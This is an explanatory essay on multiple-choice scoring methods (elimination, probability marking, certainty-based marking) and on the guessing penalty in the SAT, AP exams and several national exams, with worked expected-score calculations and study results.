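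In the elimination format, which Coombs, Milholland and Womer studied in 1956, examinees cross out every option they believe is wrong. On a question with k options, each wrong option they cross out earns 1/(k-1) of a point, and crossing out the right answer loses a full point. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) includes this rule among the several exam formats it applies to 31 language models.

In the "whelp" example, crossing out a wrong option earns a quarter-point. The examinee crosses out snail, scratch and grindstone and earns ¾ of a point, whether the answer is puppy or duck. Crossing out duck as well would have a 60% chance of gaining another quarter-point and a 40% chance of losing a full point. That is an average loss of a quarter-point, so the examinee should leave duck in.

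The same calculation works for any option. If an option has a probability c of being right, crossing it out changes the score by an average of

(1-c)/(k-1) - c

which is positive when c is below 1/k. Examinees should therefore cross out every option that is less likely to be right than a blind guess.

Under elimination scoring, crossing out all but one option gives the same score as picking that option under formula scoring. If the remaining option is right, the examinee earns 1 point. If it is wrong, they have crossed out k-2 wrong options and the right answer, so they score -1/(k-1). Elimination scoring therefore offers every choice that formula scoring does, and adds others for people with partial knowledge.

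The extra choices reduce the effect of luck on scores. Suppose an examinee narrows each of 20 five-option questions to two equally likely options. Under formula scoring, an examinee who guesses on all of them earns 7.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Under elimination scoring, the same examinee earns 15 points for certain.

Elimination scoring raises marks even when test-takers know no more, so an examiner who switches to it has to write harder questions or raise the pass mark. It can also punish a false belief heavily, since someone who crosses out only the right answer loses a full point, compared with a quarter-point for a wrong answer under formula scoring.

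Elimination scoring doesn't remove the effect of caution either. On a five-option question, a neutral person will cross out an option if its chance of being right is below 20%. A person who gives losses double weight, and treats each crossing-out as a separate gamble, will do so only if the chance is below 11%, and will therefore leave in some options that they should cross out.

### Elimination compared with negative marking

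*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* compares an elimination format with negatively marked single-answer questions. In the study, 176 undergraduates answered the same questions in both formats. Elimination raised their scores and satisfaction and reduced their reported anxiety, without introducing a gender bias. But the test was voluntary and did not count toward a grade, so students may have taken risks they would avoid in a real exam. Answering each question in both formats could also have changed how they thought about it.

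In *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (2018), Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium analyzed the results of 683 medical students who took final exams in pediatrics and gynecology. The questions had five options. All the students had previously taken exams with negative marking.

To avoid raising marks, Leuven used a scoring rule by Arnold and Arnold that gives less credit for partial knowledge than the original elimination rule. One way to reduce the credit is to award only what a random guess among the remaining options would earn on average under formula scoring. Someone who narrows a five-option question to two would then get ⅜ of a point instead of ¾. Examinees who find the two options equally likely still avoid the luck of a guess, but they no longer score higher on average than if they had guessed.

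First-year master's students took the pediatrics exam with elimination and the gynecology exam with negative marking. Second-year students did the reverse. Vanderoost and colleagues analyzed each course separately and adjusted for gender and grade average. Within each exam, the two groups differed in both format and year of study, so either could explain a difference between them. Year of study is a less likely explanation if elimination has the same effect in both exams, because the groups swapped formats.

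Elimination did not raise average marks, but it reduced the number of blank answers, and there were strong indications that it reduced guessing. A student who would have left a question blank can cross out one option and still avoid choosing an answer, so the fall in blanks doesn't necessarily mean that students became bolder. Only about 27% of students returned the questionnaire, but those who did preferred elimination and reported less stress, and their grades were similar to those of the whole group.

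The options people cross out also give the examiner more data for estimating ability. *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* applies item response theory to this data and finds that it gives more accurate estimates than a single answer does. But someone who gives puppy a 60% chance and duck 40% would cross out the same options as someone who gives them 50% each.

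### Stating a probability for every option

In probability marking, examinees assign each option a probability, and the probabilities must add up to 1. Massengill and Shuford write that Toda in Japan, van Naerssen and de Finetti in Europe, and Roby in the United States developed such methods independently. Shuford, Albert and Massengill combined and extended these methods in 1966.

The difficulty is finding a scoring rule that gives examinees a reason to report what they believe. The obvious rule, awarding the probability they gave to the right answer, rewards them for overstating their confidence. In the "whelp" example, honestly reporting 60% for puppy and 40% for the other option earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52 points, while reporting 100% for puppy earns an average of 0.60. Examinees would do best by putting 100% on the option they favor, and the format would again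 collect only a single answer.

A proper scoring rule is one under which reporting one's true probabilities gives the best expected score. Two common ones are the quadratic and logarithmic rules. If r is the probability reported for the right answer, they award

quadratic: 2r - (sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities)

logarithmic: ln r

To see why honesty is best under the quadratic rule, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the examinee's true probabilities and r₁, r₂ and so on the reported ones. The average score works out as

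(sum of the p²) - (sum of the (p - r)²)

The examinee's report affects only the second part, which is smallest when every r equals the corresponding p. In the example, an honest report still averages 0.52 points, but reporting 100% for puppy now averages 0.20.

The logarithmic rule takes a slightly different argument. Suppose an examinee moves a tiny amount of probability, d, from option B to option A. The score rises by about d/r₁ if A is right and falls by about d/r₂ if B is right, where r₁ and r₂ are the reported probabilities of A and B. The average change is

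d(p₁/r₁ - p₂/r₂)

The move is worthwhile as long as p/r is larger for A than for B. Once p/r is the same for every option, the examinee can't improve the report. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so this happens only when the examinee reports honestly.

Bickel splits the average logarithmic score into a part that depends on how much the student knows and a part lost when the student misreports that knowledge. Students who report accurate probabilities can therefore raise their average score only by learning more.

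### Unlimited loss under the logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, a student who gives the right answer a probability of zero loses an unlimited number of points, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Bickel used this rule in a graduate course on decision analysis, where the midterm had 15 four-option questions. He rescaled it so that giving the right answer 100% earned 6.67 points, for an exam maximum of 100, and giving each option 25% earned nothing. The next table compares this with a quadratic rule on the same scale, assuming the student spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

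| Probability given to the right answer | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | -2.9 | -4.4 |
| 1% | -4.9 | -15.5 |
| 0% | -5.2 | unlimited loss |

The lowest quadratic score on this scale is -11.1, for someone who assigns 100% to a wrong option. Under the logarithmic rule, each tenfold reduction in the probability assigned to the right answer lowers the score by another 11 points, and assigning it zero meant failing or dropping the course.

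Bickel regards the unlimited loss as a benefit, because it teaches students never to rule out a possibility completely. To prevent accidents, he let them sign a "safe harbor" statement that replaced every zero with a small number of their choice, such as 0.001. This limited the loss, but a student who chose 0.001 would still lose about 26.5 points on a question if they had assigned zero to the correct answer.

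This is defensible in a course on decisions, where students hear the rules in the first lecture and can drop the course, but it would be much harder to defend in a national exam, where one misread question could outweigh dozens of right answers. Poizner and colleagues used a truncated logarithmic rule, which limits the loss. The limit slightly weakens the incentive to report probabilities honestly, because examinees lose nothing more by reporting zero instead of any probability below a certain level.

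A quadratic rule also avoids unlimited loss, but with more than two options, the score depends on how a student divides probability among the wrong answers as well as on how much they give the right one. On a four-option question, students who give the right answer anything from 27% to 40% can get the same quadratic score. Bickel calculated that on a typical midterm question, about 6% of students would have scored lower than someone who had given the right answer a smaller probability. On one question, more than 28% would have.

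The choice of rule usually makes less difference to a whole exam than to a single question. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports a correlation of 0.991 between students' ranks under the two rules over all 15 questions, but about a tenth of students would have fallen by around 7.5% in rank under the quadratic rule. The reversals on individual questions may matter more to students than to the examiner, because they are easy to notice and hard to justify.

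### What the classroom results show

Over five semesters, 1,030 students took Bickel's midterm and gave 61,800 probabilities. He grouped these into narrow bands and checked how often the options in each band were right. Most bands were close to perfectly calibrated. The clear exceptions were those centered on 2.5%, 67.5%, 92.5% and 97.5%.

These students were unusually well prepared, since they were studying probability and practiced with weekly quizzes that counted toward their grade. Nearly 40% of the probabilities were also below 5%, so many were for options that students could easily dismiss. Good calibration across a class can also hide individual errors, since one student's overconfidence can offset another's underconfidence. The lowest score, -50, went to a student who was very sure of their knowledge, while some students who reported more doubt were among the top scorers.

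The instructor also learned things from the probabilities that single answers would have missed. On one midterm taken by 166 students, 81% favored the right answer to one question, but the average probability they gave it was only 69%. On another question, the right answer averaged less than 25%, and students thought one wrong option was more than twice as likely. Most of the class had a false belief, which the instructor could then correct.

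A risk-averse person may report probabilities that are more even than their beliefs, because this narrows the range of possible scores. In an extreme case that Murphy and Winkler calculated for a quadratic rule with two outcomes, someone who believed the chance was 90% should have reported about 64%.

Bickel found that the distortion is usually much smaller, and often smallest under the logarithmic rule. In his example, a very cautious student has 70 of 100 course points and would accept a 1% chance of dropping to zero only if the other 99% brought the total to 100. Even this student should hedge by no more than 3 percentage points if no question is worth more than about 1.5% of the course.

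A long entrance exam could meet that condition, but when only the top candidates win places, a high average score is less useful than a chance of an exceptional one. Bickel cites work by Lichtendahl and Winkler showing that competition between two forecasters should push them toward more extreme reports. His students' calibration suggests that this wasn't a serious problem in his course, though he notes that the effects of hedging and competition could partly cancel out.

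Poizner and colleagues tested whether the extra information makes scores more reliable. They gave 507 psychology students questions on obscure topics such as Kentucky rifles, with fact sheets that let each student rule out between one and four of the five options. One group reported probabilities, another ranked the options, and the third picked a single answer. Probability marking and ranking gave more reliable scores than single answers, and a further experiment with an ordinary vocabulary test gave the same result.

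The first experiment probably overstates the advantage. The researchers chose a mix of fact sheets that would, in theory, make the formats differ clearly in reliability, and 106 of the 169 students in each group could narrow the questions to two options. The vocabulary test is better evidence for real exams because the students relied on their own knowledge.

### Three levels of certainty

Certainty-based marking, which Gardner-Medwin developed, is simpler. Examinees pick one answer and choose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that number of marks. A wrong answer loses no marks at level 1, two at level 2 and six at level 3.

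If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average marks are

level 1: p

level 2: 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2

level 3: 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6

Level 2 is better than level 1 when 4p - 2 is larger than p, or when p is above ⅔ (67%). Level 3 is better than level 2 when 9p - 6 is larger than 4p - 2, or when p is above 80%.

| Chance of being right | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
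| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | -1.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

Examinees score best when they choose the level that matches their true confidence, so the format rewards honesty as a proper scoring rule does, but with only three possible reports. A guess at level 1 can't lose marks, so the format doesn't discourage guessing, but a lucky guess at that level earns only a third as much as a right answer at level 3.

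Misjudged confidence can lower a score. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 60% of the time will choose level 3 and lose an average of 0.6 marks per question, when level 1 would have gained them 0.6. Caution can lower a score too. A person who gives losses double weight will move to level 2 only above 80% confidence and to level 3 only above 89%. With a 75% chance of being right, they will choose level 1 and average a quarter of a mark less than they would at level 2.

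Students do seem to behave this way. *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items* reports risk aversion on questions they were likely to get right, where choosing a higher level earns the most. A consistent reluctance to choose level 3 could also make scores look more reliable, as omissions could under formula scoring.

In the SAT study mentioned earlier, men's lead was not significant once students rated their confidence, but this at most suggests that the format is fair to women. Under certainty-based marking, women who want better odds before answering, like those in Baldiga's experiment, would have no reason to leave a question blank, but they could still lose marks by choosing lower certainty levels than equally confident men.

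### How much partial knowledge is worth

The formats differ greatly in how much credit they give for partial knowledge. Suppose an examinee narrows a five-option question to a few equally likely options, one of which is right. The table below shows their average score, rescaled so that someone who knows nothing averages 0 and someone certain of the right answer earns 1. Under formula scoring and certainty-based marking, the examinee picks one of the remaining options at random.

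| Options left | Formula scoring | Elimination | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Certainty-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

These differences can change which student scores higher. Suppose one student narrows each of two questions to two options, while another is certain of one answer and knows nothing about the other question. The first student scores higher on average under the original elimination rule and the logarithmic rule, and the second scores higher under the other three. Which student should score higher depends on what the test is for, so an examiner can't work it out mathematically. In a medical exam, for instance, being certain of one diagnosis may be more useful than being half sure of two.

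The quadratic rule gives the same average credit as formula scoring in every row. Its advantage is that the credit is certain, while under formula scoring each result depends on luck.

*A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo, 1997) compared seven formats in a large experiment. The researchers used tests in four subject areas, gave different formats to different people, and judged the results by six criteria. No format was best overall, because the results depended on the subject. People also used the new formats' features more than the researchers had expected. This is evidence against the worry that examinees would ignore those features and mark a single answer as usual.

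Ben-Simon and colleagues also found that more able people were, on average, better judges of what they knew and so could gain more from these formats. This may improve a ranking by widening the gap between strong and weak candidates, but some of that gap then comes from skill at judging one's own knowledge. Weak candidates can lose marks twice, once for knowing less and again for not recognizing it. An examiner who wants to measure only subject knowledge would count the second loss as an error.

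### Why few high-stakes exams use these formats

Massengill and Shuford wrote in 1966 that the new methods looked like "the beginning of a revolution" in psychometrics. They believed probability marking could replace single answers on all tests except those with heavy time pressure. But few high-stakes exams have adopted it or the other two formats.

One obstacle is that examinees need training to use these formats. Before using a four-page set of instructions for probability marking, Poizner and colleagues tested it on 32 students, who averaged 7.6 out of 8 on a comprehension test. University students can evidently learn the format, but Poizner and colleagues expected it to be hard to teach to most examinees and impossible to teach to some. Elimination is simpler, yet Leuven gave its medical students an information session, a special lecture, a web page, an online practice module and a printed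 summary during the exam. A national exam board would have to prepare every candidate equally well, or those with better coaching would gain an advantage.

These formats also take longer, and an examiner could use the extra time to ask more ordinary questions. If a format needs 50% more time per question, it should be compared with a conventional test that is 50% longer. The added length would raise a reliability of 0.80 to about 0.86, so the new format would have to exceed 0.86 to be worth using. In the research by Hakstian and Kansup that Andrà and Magnano cite, the advantage disappeared when tests took equally long.

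When a scoring format is complex, an examinee who misunderstands it or enters the wrong probability can lose marks despite knowing the answer. Poizner and colleagues note that probability marking would be perfectly reliable in theory, but that such mistakes could add more error than the extra information removes. For this reason, they also tested ranking, which collects less information but is easier to teach, and for which an honest answer is always the best strategy.

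*Check The Scoreboard* lists test anxiety among the drawbacks that have limited adoption of these formats. The two comparisons of elimination with negative marking found less anxiety under elimination, but their students were used to losing marks for errors. A format with deductions may relieve those students but worry candidates who have only taken exams without a penalty.

Equally knowledgeable people can still get different scores under these formats. Cautious examinees no longer have to leave a question blank, but they can still cross out too few options, hedge their probabilities or choose too low a level of certainty. Overconfident people can do worse than before, because a single error can lose them 6 marks under certainty-based marking and much more under the logarithmic rule. An exam board that wants scores to depend less on temperament can more simply drop the penalty and tell everyone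 to answer every question.

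## Why the College Board dropped the penalty from AP exams and the SAT

In May 2011, the College Board stopped deducting points for wrong answers on Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which high school students take to earn college credit (College Board, 2010). It announced the same change for the SAT in March 2014, and students first took the new version in March 2016.

Both programs had used the neutral penalty. They deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer on a five-option question, the usual SAT format, and a third of a point for one on a four-option AP question.

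### The AP exams

The news about AP leaked two days before the official announcement on August 16, 2010, when *College Board Eliminates Guessing Penalty for AP’s* (2010), a post on a college admissions blog, quoted a memo to schools.

Diamond Bar High School's *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced* appears to reproduce the full announcement. In it, the Board said research had found scoring valid both with and without the deduction, and gave an administrative reason for the change. As AP grew, the Board had to write more versions of each exam for students around the world and make sure they were equally difficult. Written answers count heavily in AP scores, which complicated this work, and the Board said counting only right answers would "streamline" it. Nicholson (2010), in *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*, quotes a Board representative who gave the same reason.

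The Board didn't explain how the deduction made versions harder to compare. One likely reason is that formula scores depend on both right and wrong answers, include fractions and can fall below zero, while a number-right score is just a count of right answers.

In *AP promotes answering all* (2010), an article in the student newspaper The Oracle, an AP teacher reported a different explanation. The teacher said that "AP conference people" had found that the penalty was lowering girls' grades because girls skipped questions to avoid it. This fits the evidence that women omit more questions, but it is secondhand, and the Board did not mention gender in its announcement.

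### Rescoring AP answers without the deduction

The College Board funded a research program on AP data at a University of Iowa center from 2007 to 2011 (Kolen and Lee, 2016, *Mixed-Format Tests*). *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams* (Powers and Brennan, 2009), a report from that center, compared the two scoring rules. The report may have influenced the decision, but the Board did not name any particular study in the announcement.

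Powers and Brennan used the answers of 20,000 students on each of two exams. AP Biology had 100 multiple-choice questions and four written ones, and AP World History had 70 multiple-choice questions and three written ones. They scored the multiple-choice questions with and without the quarter-point deduction. Without it, scores on the multiple-choice section were slightly more reliable, but combined scores for both sections were somewhat less reliable.

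A difference in scale may explain part of this. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1.25 points with the deduction and 1 point without it. Formula scores are therefore more spread out, which gives the multiple-choice section more weight in the combined score. That section was much more reliable than the written one, so the added weight can make the combined score more reliable even if the deduction doesn't improve measurement.

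The Biology results fit this explanation. The covariance between the two sections, a measure of how much their scores rise and fall together, was 0.34 with the deduction and 0.29 without it. If nobody had omitted a question, the change of scale alone would have reduced it to about 0.27.

A more serious limitation of the comparison is that the students knew about the deduction when they took the exams. Rescoring gives no points for the questions they left blank, but under number-right scoring they would have had a reason to answer them. Powers and Brennan call their number-right results an approximation at best and warn against concluding that either rule is better. The study is compatible with the Board's claim that both rules are valid, but it can't show how students would respond to the change.

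### The reasons given for the SAT

The College Board (2014) announced the redesigned SAT on March 5, 2014. It described number-right scoring as a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to choose the best answer to every question. It published draft specifications in April. *College Board Details New SAT Redesign With Release of Test Specs* (Adams, 2014) reports that the Board also wanted to remove "extraneous test-taking strategies." *College Board Unveils 'Draft' Materials for New SAT* (Adams, 2014) reports that it wanted students to give their best answer without fear of a penalty.

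In 1953, the Board introduced the deduction partly because some people thought it wrong to tell students to guess at things they knew nothing about. By 2014 it was more concerned about students who had a reasonable answer but were afraid to give it. Most of the experiments described earlier support this concern, since people usually did better than chance on questions they had left blank.

The Board's claim about test-taking strategies is only partly right. Students no longer have to decide whether a question is worth answering, but they now gain on average by saving a few seconds at the end to fill in answers to questions they haven't read. Under the old rule, these guesses didn't raise scores on average.

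The blogger Mark Palko raised a similar objection in *The SAT and the penalty for NOT guessing* (2014), arguing that the SAT had never penalized guessing because a guess did not lower a student's expected score. In *Creating a Lenin-style democracy* (2014), Gelman contrasts Palko's view with a claim in the New York Times Magazine that the deduction required "a time-consuming risk analysis." Palko replied that the right strategy, giving your best guess, was "embarrassingly simple."

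Budescu and Bar-Hillel's proof supports Palko, at least for students who want the highest expected score. But many students didn't know that strategy, and Frary observed that some agonized over whether to guess. The deduction could therefore waste students' time even though they didn't need to analyze the risk.

### What else changed on the SAT

The Board changed much more than the scoring rule in 2016.

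| Feature | Old SAT | New SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Options per multiple-choice question | 5 | 4 |
| Deduction for a wrong answer | ¼ point | none |
| Main section scores | reading, math, writing | reading and writing, math |
| Highest total score | 2400 | 1600 |
| Essay | required, 25 minutes | optional, 50 minutes |
| Time, excluding the optional essay | 3 hours 45 minutes | 3 hours |

The new test also used fewer obscure words, covered a narrower range of math topics, and required students to find evidence in a passage. The College Board's *SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2017) calls the versions before and after March 2016 the "old SAT" and the "new SAT."

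The Board's research had found that a fifth answer option added little to a question's value as a measurement and sometimes made the question worse. But a blind guess is more likely to be right with four options, so the Board would have had to raise the penalty from a quarter of a point to a third so that blind guessing still neither raised nor lowered scores on average.

With so many changes at once, a comparison of scores before and after March 2016 can't isolate the effect of dropping the penalty. *The Disadvantaging of Female Testers*, an article by the test preparation company Compass Prep, reports that the proportion of women in the top score ranges fell after the redesign. Dropping the penalty may not be the cause, because math also went from one of three section scores to one of two, and men have tended to score higher than women on SAT math. That change could have reduced women's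 share of the top scores even if dropping the penalty helped them. Chile's reform is better evidence because its exam changed much less.

The College Board does not appear to have published a study that isolates the effect of dropping the deduction from either exam. It could measure this effect by repeating the comparison Angoff and Schrader made decades earlier, in which equivalent groups answered the same questions under different instructions.

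### Whether the change made scores noisier

EdSurge, an education news site, quoted Walt Hickey of the data journalism site FiveThirtyEight, who objected that the College Board was adding "statistical noise" to the scores by encouraging guessing.

He is right that blind guesses add luck to scores, but the old rule only made guessing neutral on average, so for students who already answered every question, scores would be no noisier without the penalty. For others, the added noise depends on how many questions they used to omit, and it is small for someone who omitted only one or two.

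Howard Wainer, a statistician who had worked for ETS for 21 years, expected dropping the penalty to have a small effect. In *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, a column in the magazine *Chance* that he republished as a book chapter (Wainer, 2015), he recalled that the correlation between formula scores and number-right scores was very close to one. He still thought the change would probably make scores slightly less accurate, because the penalty must have deterred some random guessing.

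A correlation that high would mean that the choice of rule hardly affects most students' ranks, though it can still matter for individuals. If the correlation were 0.99 and each set of scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, the difference between a student's two scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 points. Wainer was also relying on memory, and a correlation between two ways of scoring the same answer sheets can't show how students would change their answers under a new rule.

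In the Chance column, Wainer also suggested that the Board had announced the end of the deduction to distract attention from its retreat on the writing section. He compared this to a story about Dartmouth College, which changed its mascot when it began admitting women. Alumni were supposedly so angry about the mascot that they hardly noticed the women. Wainer's explanation of the Board's motives is speculation. If the Board did intend a distraction, it didn't work very well, since the Los Angeles Times put the essay first in its headline, *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers*.

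### Students who don't know that they should guess

The sociologist James Loewen objected to both the old advice and the new rule. *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse* (Loewen, 2014) quotes an official guide that told students to guess only as "a last resort" and said that guessing "may" help if they could eliminate an option. Loewen considered this misleading, because students who correctly eliminate an option always gain on average by guessing.

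Loewen is right about this, and the guide's wording was much too cautious. But the Board did not always hide the benefits of guessing. *College Board Eliminates Guessing Penalty for AP's* quotes AP advice that informed guessing was "usually to your advantage" for students who could rule out at least one option.

Loewen thought the new rule would be worse because students without expensive coaching would be less likely to guess. He imagined a test of 100 questions and two students. Ernie marks B for every question without reading any of them. Suzie reads slowly, answers only 15 questions and gets them all right. Under the old rule, Suzie scores 15 and Ernie averages zero. The new SAT has four options per question and no deduction, so Ernie averages 25 and beats Suzie. If she guesses at random on the other 85 questions, she averages about 36.

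The change therefore hurts Suzie only if she doesn't know that she should guess, or doesn't want to. This is probably a more serious problem than the noise that worried Hickey. A student who fills in answers to 15 questions without reading them gains 3.75 points on average over an equally able student who leaves them blank, and this advantage doesn't even out on a longer test.

Loewen's evidence that disadvantaged students guess less is weaker. His figures come from the ACT, the SAT's main rival, in 1980s Mississippi, where roughly 13% of Black test-takers and 7% of white ones did worse than the average for random guessing. He concludes that these students probably didn't finish and didn't guess. But someone who guesses every answer on 100 five-option questions has about a 46% chance of scoring below the average of 20 right. The Mississippi figures could reflect unanswered questions, more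 students who knew very little, or both.

Some GRE examinees kept leaving blanks after that exam dropped its deduction, but participants in Baldiga's untimed experiment almost never skipped a question when there was no penalty. An exam board can also explain "answer everything" more easily than the old advice about guessing from partial knowledge. The College Board's free preparation with Khan Academy, an online education nonprofit, could help students who can't afford coaching, provided it teaches them to fill in answers even to questions they haven't read.

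Another solution is to give points for blanks. In *A better way to fill in those missing bubbles in the standardized test* (2026), Gelman proposed a quarter of a point for each one, so that students would no longer need to fill in random answers at the end. That is the right credit for the new SAT's four-option questions, because a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

Under Gelman's rule, a student who left 20 unread questions blank would be certain to get 5 points, the same as the average from guessing. The disadvantage is that students would again have to decide whether a question is worth answering, and a similar credit for blank answers widened the gender gap in skipped questions in Madrid's math contest.

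### Competition with the ACT

The ACT, which didn't deduct points for wrong answers, was gaining on the SAT. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 1.8 million students took the ACT in 2013, compared with about 1.7 million for the SAT. Loewen, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the number of students taking the SAT had fallen by more than half in Michigan and by 46% in Illinois since 2006. Brown (2014), in *College Board redesigns the SAT*, notes that some colleges had also stopped requiring either test.

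Many observers saw the redesign as a response to this competition. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its story *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT*. Mark Schneider of the American Institutes for Research told Adams there was clearly "a business decision going on here," because the SAT was losing market share.

In 2010, the college admissions blog suggested that the ACT was popular partly because it had no penalty for wrong answers, and students liked not having to decide whether to risk a guess. It also predicted that the SAT might follow AP in dropping the penalty, because the College Board would find it hard to justify a deduction on one exam and not the other.

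Competition with the ACT gave the College Board a good reason to make the SAT more attractive to students, but its stated reasons may still have been sincere, since a simpler rule could both attract students and help them show what they know. Competition is a less convincing explanation for the earlier change to AP exams, which test individual subjects for college credit and do not compete directly with the ACT.

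## Which national and medical exams still penalize wrong answers

Many national exams kept deducting marks for wrong answers after the College Board stopped. India does this on its entrance exams for engineering and medicine and on the first stage of its civil service exam. Turkey and Iran do it for university admission, and Spain does it on the exam that allocates training posts to new doctors. Most of these penalties are small enough that a blind guess loses nothing on average, and on two of India's largest exams a blind guess gains marks on average.

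### The rules and what a guess is worth

Exams award different numbers of marks per question, so the answering threshold needs a more general formula. If a right answer earns a marks, a wrong one loses b and a blank earns c, answering pays on average when the probability of being right is above

(b + c)/(a + b)

The table covers ten sets of rules that give a blank a higher score than a wrong answer, and three exams without a penalty for comparison. The fourth column shows how many marks a blind guess gains or loses on average compared with a blank, on each exam's own scale.

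| Exam | Options | Right / wrong / blank | Blind guess compared with a blank | Answering threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEET (India, medicine) | 4 | +4 / -1 / 0 | +0.25 | 20% |
| JEE Main (India, engineering), multiple choice | 4 | +4 / -1 / 0 | +0.25 | 20% |
| JEE Main, numerical answers | none | +4 / -1 / 0 | almost -1 | 20% |
| GATE (India, postgraduate engineering), one-mark multiple choice | 4 | +1 / -⅓ / 0 | 0 | 25% |
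| Civil service preliminary exam (India), General Studies | 4 | +2 / -⅔ / 0 | 0 | 25% |
| University entrance exam (Turkey) | 5 | +1 / -¼ / 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Konkur (Iran, university entrance) | 4 | +3 / -1 / 0 | 0 | 25% |
| MIR (Spain, medical residency) | 4 | +3 / -1 / 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Cebraspe true-or-false papers (Brazil, public jobs) | 2 | +1 / -1 / 0 | 0 | 50% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (US math contests) | 5 | +6 / 0 / +1.5 | -0.3 | 25% |
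| SAT, multiple choice | 4 | no penalty | +0.25 | 0% |
| USMLE (US medical licensing) | varies | no penalty | +0.2 with five options | 0% |
| Dutch medical progress test | varies | no penalty, no blanks | must answer | none |

The Indian exam rules are for 2026. The NEET figures come from the National Testing Agency's *Information Bulletin NEET (UG)-2026* (2026), and the JEE Main figures come from its *Information Bulletin* (2025). The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur gives the deductions for GATE, and Physics Wallah, a test preparation company, gives the number of options. The broadcaster NDTV reports the civil service rule, which deducts a third of a question's marks for a wrong answer. The break-even result for that exam assumes four options per question, the usual number.

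The rows for Turkey, Iran, Spain, Brazil and the American math contests list long-standing rules, which the organizers can change in any year's notice. Cebraspe, for example, runs recruitment contests for many Brazilian public bodies, each with its own notice.

The severity of a deduction depends on the number of answer options as well as its size. Cebraspe deducts a full point, but its questions are true or false, so a blind guess breaks even on average. NEET and the Turkish exam both deduct a quarter of what a right answer earns, and both have a threshold of 20%. But NEET has four options and the Turkish exam has five, so a blind guess on NEET is right 25% of the time and gains a quarter of a mark on average. To make guessing neutral, the National Testing Agency would have to deduct 1⅓ marks, a third of the marks for a right answer. Iran and Spain already deduct that proportion.

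Among the multiple-choice rules in the table, only the AMC's makes a blind guess worse than a blank, and it does so without deducting points. A correct answer earns 6 points and a blank earns 1.5, while a blind guess among five options averages 1.2. A student who can eliminate one option still gains nothing on average by answering, because a 25% chance of 6 points also averages 1.5. Eliminating two options raises the average to 2, half a point more than a blank.

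### A penalty that still rewards guessing

NEET has 180 questions in 180 minutes, so some candidates will run out of time. A candidate who fills in the last 40 answers without reading the questions gains 10 marks on average, with a standard deviation of about 14 and an 18% chance of losing marks. An equally able candidate who leaves those 40 blank for fear of the deduction gives up that average gain.

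The rules for faulty questions also slightly favor answering. If every option is acceptable, the National Testing Agency gives full marks only to candidates who attempted the question. If it drops a question, everyone gets full marks, including those who left it blank.

Some published advice discourages guessing. *JEE Main 2027 Exam Pattern for Paper 1 and 2*, from the Indian education site Jagran Josh, warns students that they may lose important marks if they answer everything and some answers are wrong. A student who leaves 20 multiple-choice questions blank for this reason gives up 5 of the exam's 300 marks on average, although an unlucky guesser can still lose marks. Loewen worried that SAT students without coaching would lose marks in the same way.

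JEE Main gives candidates a further reason to guess. It takes place twice a year, and the National Testing Agency ranks people who sit both sessions by their better result. Unlucky guesses in one session therefore matter less, because a candidate can make up for them in the other.

Suppose a candidate guesses blindly on 20 multiple-choice questions in each of two sessions. The guesses add 5 marks per session on average, with a standard deviation of 9.7. If the sessions differed only by luck, the better one would include an average of about 10.5 marks from guessing. In practice, the benefit of taking the better session is smaller, because the questions and the candidate's preparation also differ and the agency converts raw marks to a common scale. Some benefit would remain even under a neutral penalty, where blind guesses add nothing on average, because it comes from the spread of the results.

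### Two policies for numerical answers

Indian exams differ on whether they penalize wrong answers to questions without answer options. JEE Main has 15 questions with whole-number answers, five in each subject, and deducts one mark for each wrong answer. Careers360's *JEE Mains 2022* reports that the testing agency introduced this deduction in 2022, after promising no negative marking for the numerical section in that year's information bulletin. GATE deducts nothing for a wrong numerical answer.

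GATE's policy of not penalizing wrong numerical answers fits the traditional reason for a penalty, which is to offset marks gained by lucky guesses, better than JEE Main's does. Someone who types in a number at random will almost never be right. If the chance of success is 1%, a blind guess on JEE Main loses an average of 0.95 marks, whereas a neutral deduction would make the average zero.

However, the threshold on these questions is still 20%. A student who has narrowed the answer to two equally likely values should give one of them, which gains 1.5 marks on average. The deduction discourages only answers that the student thinks have less than a 20% chance of being right, such as the result of a calculation that went wrong. It may be useful to an examiner who wants students to check their work, but that is a different purpose from correcting for guessing.

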